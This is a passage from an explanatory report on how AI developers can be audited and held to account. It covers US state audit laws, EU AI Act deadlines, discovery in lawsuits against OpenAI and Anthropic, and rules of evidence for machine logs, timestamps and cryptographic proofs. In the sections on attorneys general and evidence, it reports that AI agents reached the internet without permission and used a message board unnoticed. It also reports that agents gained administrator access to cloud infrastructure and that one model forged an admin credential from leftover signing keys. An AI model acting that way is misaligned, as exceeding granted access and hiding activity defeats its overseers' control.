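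According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer removes from the audit report what it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety, then sends the redacted version to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. No provision gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. However, the developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so it will exist if someone subpoenas it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

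California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under the criteria the agency must consider, a verifier must be free of control by the company it assesses and may take payment from it at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Each year, the verifier must report its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence. The law does not require it to publish its findings about a particular model.

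The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from doing audits needed to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit.

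Virginia has told its officials to study licensing, and a draft federal bill would have the national government license verifiers. Most of these rules take effect later than the headlines suggested.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | The Illinois law takes effect, except for its audits |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the EU market before August 2025 must comply |
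| 2 December 2027 | The EU's logging duty begins for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty begins; California's criteria for verifiers are due |
| August 2028 | The EU's logging duty begins for high-risk AI inside regulated products |
| 1 January 2029 | California bars unregistered auditors |

### Who chooses the auditor

In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, while in Europe the Commission appoints its own experts. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they share staff or resources with a provider and what contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. But if the Commission considered appointing METR, it would have to take into account METR's free credits from OpenAI, and it might also have to take into account credits from OpenAI's competitors.

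Even organisations that refuse cash have ties to explain. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the institute's funders, who include current and former employees of leading AI companies below executive level, and says that none provides a majority of its money. Another funder is Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill. Fathom has therefore promoted the market for private verifiers and also funds a group that has carried out a pilot audit. Both facts are public, and neither shows that an audit was wrong, but a hostile lawyer would ask about them.

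The laws also don't specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking. A judge who knew an audit's level would know what it could have missed, such as a hidden training run. Cost will push companies towards the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a year at either of the top two levels costs more than the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois.

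### Whether certified verifiers would protect the public

SB 813 originally gave companies a strong reason to get certified. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which someone harmed by the model would have had to overcome, largely with evidence the developer held. The final law drops this presumption. An audit that followed a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

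The Business Software Alliance (2026), the software industry's main trade group, still objected that companies would feel forced to buy voluntary audits in case a court asked why they had none. It wanted the law to state that going without an audit could not establish fault. It also complained that verifiers need no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods, even though a state designation would lead courts and customers to trust them. OpenAI, a member of the group, supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

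The complaint about qualifications is valid and matters to the public at least as much as to the industry, because a weak verifier with an official title could help a careless company in front of a jury. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bills, expects reputation to keep verifiers honest, as it does accounting firms. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But fear of collapse did not make Andersen catch the fraud, and Enron's investors lost their money.

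After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage suggests an equivalent for AI that could impose fines or withdraw accreditation. He also worries about auditors producing many poor audits for profit. California's agency will do part of this job, since it can investigate alleged violations and end a verifier's designation. The law as signed protects companies much less than its first version would have, but the public will gain little from it unless developers volunteer for audits and someone publishes the results.

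### What a litigant can get from a developer

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. In the New York Times case against OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

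The two sides then argued over who would choose the evidence. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that matched its search terms, but the court ordered it to produce the whole sample. The order gave the plaintiffs material that nobody had filtered by keyword, which METR's investigators lacked at first. A keyword search might have missed newspaper articles reproduced with a few words changed. A large sample also helps in finding rare events. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples.

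Inspecting training data is more awkward. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see trade secrets and how. For source code and training data, that often means a controlled room like the one in San Francisco. Experts who work on an opponent's computer can lose their own work as well as the evidence. In November 2024, the newspapers told the court that their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the inspection, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased search results from one of the machines set aside for it. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested.

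Discovery can establish facts that no hash can, such as where a developer got its training files. When a group of authors sued Anthropic over the books it had collected for training, that information was available only from the company's records and staff. In June 2025 the judge, relying on internal records, found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

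American courts also have a partial remedy for missing records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if electronic evidence that a party had a duty to keep is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nothing can replace it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or can decide the case against that party. Unlike a Merkle tree, this rule gives a developer a reason to keep complete logs. But the other side has to show that the records existed and that somebody destroyed them on purpose. The newspapers' allegation that OpenAI deleted conversations raises similar questions.

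The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give Europeans something similar for a narrower set of claims. A person who presents a plausible case that a defective product harmed them can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a newspaper with a copyright claim.

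### The attorneys general and Hugging Face

A state attorney general can investigate before anyone sues. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026, the same week the company published its technical report. Other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence that a court can enforce. A request to preserve documents produces nothing immediately, but it puts the company on notice, so later deletion would be much harder to explain as routine. The attorneys general can ask about matters that OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry, such as OpenAI's safeguards. Axios reports that an internal team had noticed agents using the message board, and reaching the internet without permission, a month before the alert on 27 June. Investigators could learn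 from the company's later internal messages who knew and what they decided, which no record of the model's behaviour contains.

### What a rival can do

A competitor that is not in a lawsuit is limited to publicly available information, which the new laws will add to. European providers must publish a summary of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and developers covered by the state laws must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. These are the developer's own statements, but they are on record, and a rival can compare them with how the product behaves.

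A rival in Europe can also complain. 高 reports that any person or company can report a suspected violation through the AI Office's public tool, and that companies building on another firm's model have a separate channel. If the Commission opens a case because one of these companies complained, it must let that company comment before closing the case. The complainant cannot see the evidence, because the Commission must keep business secrets confidential. Even the accused provider's staff see only a redacted file, though its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest under strict terms.

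An American company that loses business because of a competitor's false advertising can sue, including over a false claim about an AI model. But it has to set out plausible facts before it gets discovery, so it needs some evidence to obtain more. A statistical test showing that an API doesn't match the advertised model might be enough. Even then, a protective order would probably restrict the most sensitive material to the suing company's outside lawyers and experts. The company's own engineers might never see the proof, and would learn that the claim was false only from the judgment.

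Rival governments would not accept each other's courts, so they would need either an agreement that provides for its own inspections or evidence that each side can check alone.

### Machine records under the American rules of evidence

Evidence a litigant obtains must still be admissible. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For a machine's record, the party can do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that the system gives accurate results.

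Two provisions added to the US Federal Rules of Evidence in 2017 let a party authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of a live witness, provided it gives its opponent notice and a fair chance to object. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which the committee that drafted the rule said are usually authenticated by matching their hashes to those of the originals.

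Suppose an expert copies chatbot logs from a developer's drive, hashes the original and the copy, finds that the values match, and signs a certificate under Rule 902(14). The court can then accept the copy as faithful without the expert having to testify. Someone who understands the logging system still has to vouch for the original by certifying under Rule 902(13) that the system works properly, and the person best placed to do so is usually one of the developer's engineers. The checker therefore still has to trust the developer's word, though an engineer who signs a false certificate risks prosecution.

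Opponents can challenge the certificate by disputing the reliability of the system. OpenAI's logs from July 2026 would be an obvious candidate. According to Axios, its agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure on 19 July. Another internal model used signing-key material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential. A judge might still admit logs from the affected systems, because the standard under Rule 901 is low, but the jury could give them little weight. Roots that outside witnesses had co-signed before 19 July would rebut much of this challenge.

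Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court. American courts generally do not count a record that a machine produced by itself as hearsay, because no person made a statement, but a written incident report is a person's statement. An opponent can still use OpenAI's report against OpenAI, since the rules allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. To rely on the report in its own defence, OpenAI would need an exception, such as the one for routine business records. A judge can refuse that exception if the way the record was prepared suggests it is untrustworthy.

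A proposed Rule 707 would apply to machine output of a kind that would normally need expert testimony. A party offering such output without an expert would have to meet the same standard as for an expert, by showing sufficient data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would cover GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the OpenAI transcripts, for example. Before a lawyer could present a jury with the model's finding that no agent had alerted a human, someone would have to defend the method and address the model's known tendency to leave out data.

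The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. On the normal timetable, the proposal could not take effect before December 2027. Until then, judges must apply the existing rules to such evidence.

### Timestamps and ledgers under European law

The EU gives some cryptographic records a stronger legal position than American courts do. A "qualified" timestamp comes from a provider that national authorities supervise, and it ties a date to a file so that later changes are detectable. Courts throughout the EU must presume that the date is accurate and that the file has not changed since, unless the other side proves otherwise. An ordinary timestamp gets no such presumption, but a court cannot reject it merely because it is electronic or unqualified.

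A 2024 amendment created a similar category for electronic ledgers, which include blockchains and could include a transparency log. If a ledger meets the requirements and a supervised provider runs it, courts presume that its entries are intact and in the correct order. An AI developer's own log would not qualify, even with a well-built Merkle tree, unless the developer became a supervised provider or had one run the log.

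| Kind of record | What the law provides | What the opponent can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with a matching hash, United States | The court can accept it as a true copy without a live witness | Whether the original was accurate or complete |
| System log with an engineer's certificate, United States | The court can accept it as the output of a reliable system | Whether the system was reliable, and what the log means |
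| Qualified timestamp, EU | The court presumes that the date is right and the file unchanged | Whether the contents were ever true |
| Entry in a qualified ledger, EU | The court presumes that the entry is intact and in the right order | Whether the entry was true, and what nobody entered |

In an AI dispute, a qualified timestamp would be most useful on a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the model's weights. If a developer had that hash stamped on the day of a safety test, a European court would presume that the date was correct. That presumption would not cover the developer's claim that it tested those weights, and it would be easier to rebut if cryptographers showed that outsiders could forge the timestamp provider's signature.

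### Proofs and attestations in court

No court or regulator is publicly known to have relied on a remote attestation or a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model. There have been few opportunities to do so. Anthropic released FlashProve only in November 2026, and the participants in the Gemini trial were volunteers whose full results are confidential. SB 813 calls for would-be verifiers to describe the technologies they plan to use, so California's agency may be among the first public bodies to judge whether such methods are good enough.

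In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China accepted a hash stored on public blockchains as evidence in a copyright case, a simpler tool than a proof of inference. A company had captured the web page that it said infringed its rights, hashed the capture and stored the hash. The court checked both how the company had made the capture and whether the hashes matched. A court examining a proof of inference would likewise need to check how the model's input was obtained.

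In an American federal court, an expert would probably have to explain the proof. Judges decide whether to allow expert evidence partly by asking whether others can test the method, whether experts in the field have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it goes wrong. The opponent's expert can test a zero-knowledge proof by running the verifier, and mathematicians can calculate the verifier's chance of accepting a false statement. General acceptance will take longer. The opponent would also ask whether the proof fits the dispute. A FlashProve proof of one token from a whole-number version of a model would be weak evidence about a 300-word answer from the original model.

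Anyone using an attestation as evidence would need a witness who could testify about the chip. The developer's engineer can describe the software, but only the manufacturer knows how the chip's signing keys are protected, and Intel or Nvidia may not want its staff questioned about that in public. In a lawsuit over a test like the Gemini trial, the opposing party would also ask for the records of Google's attestation service.
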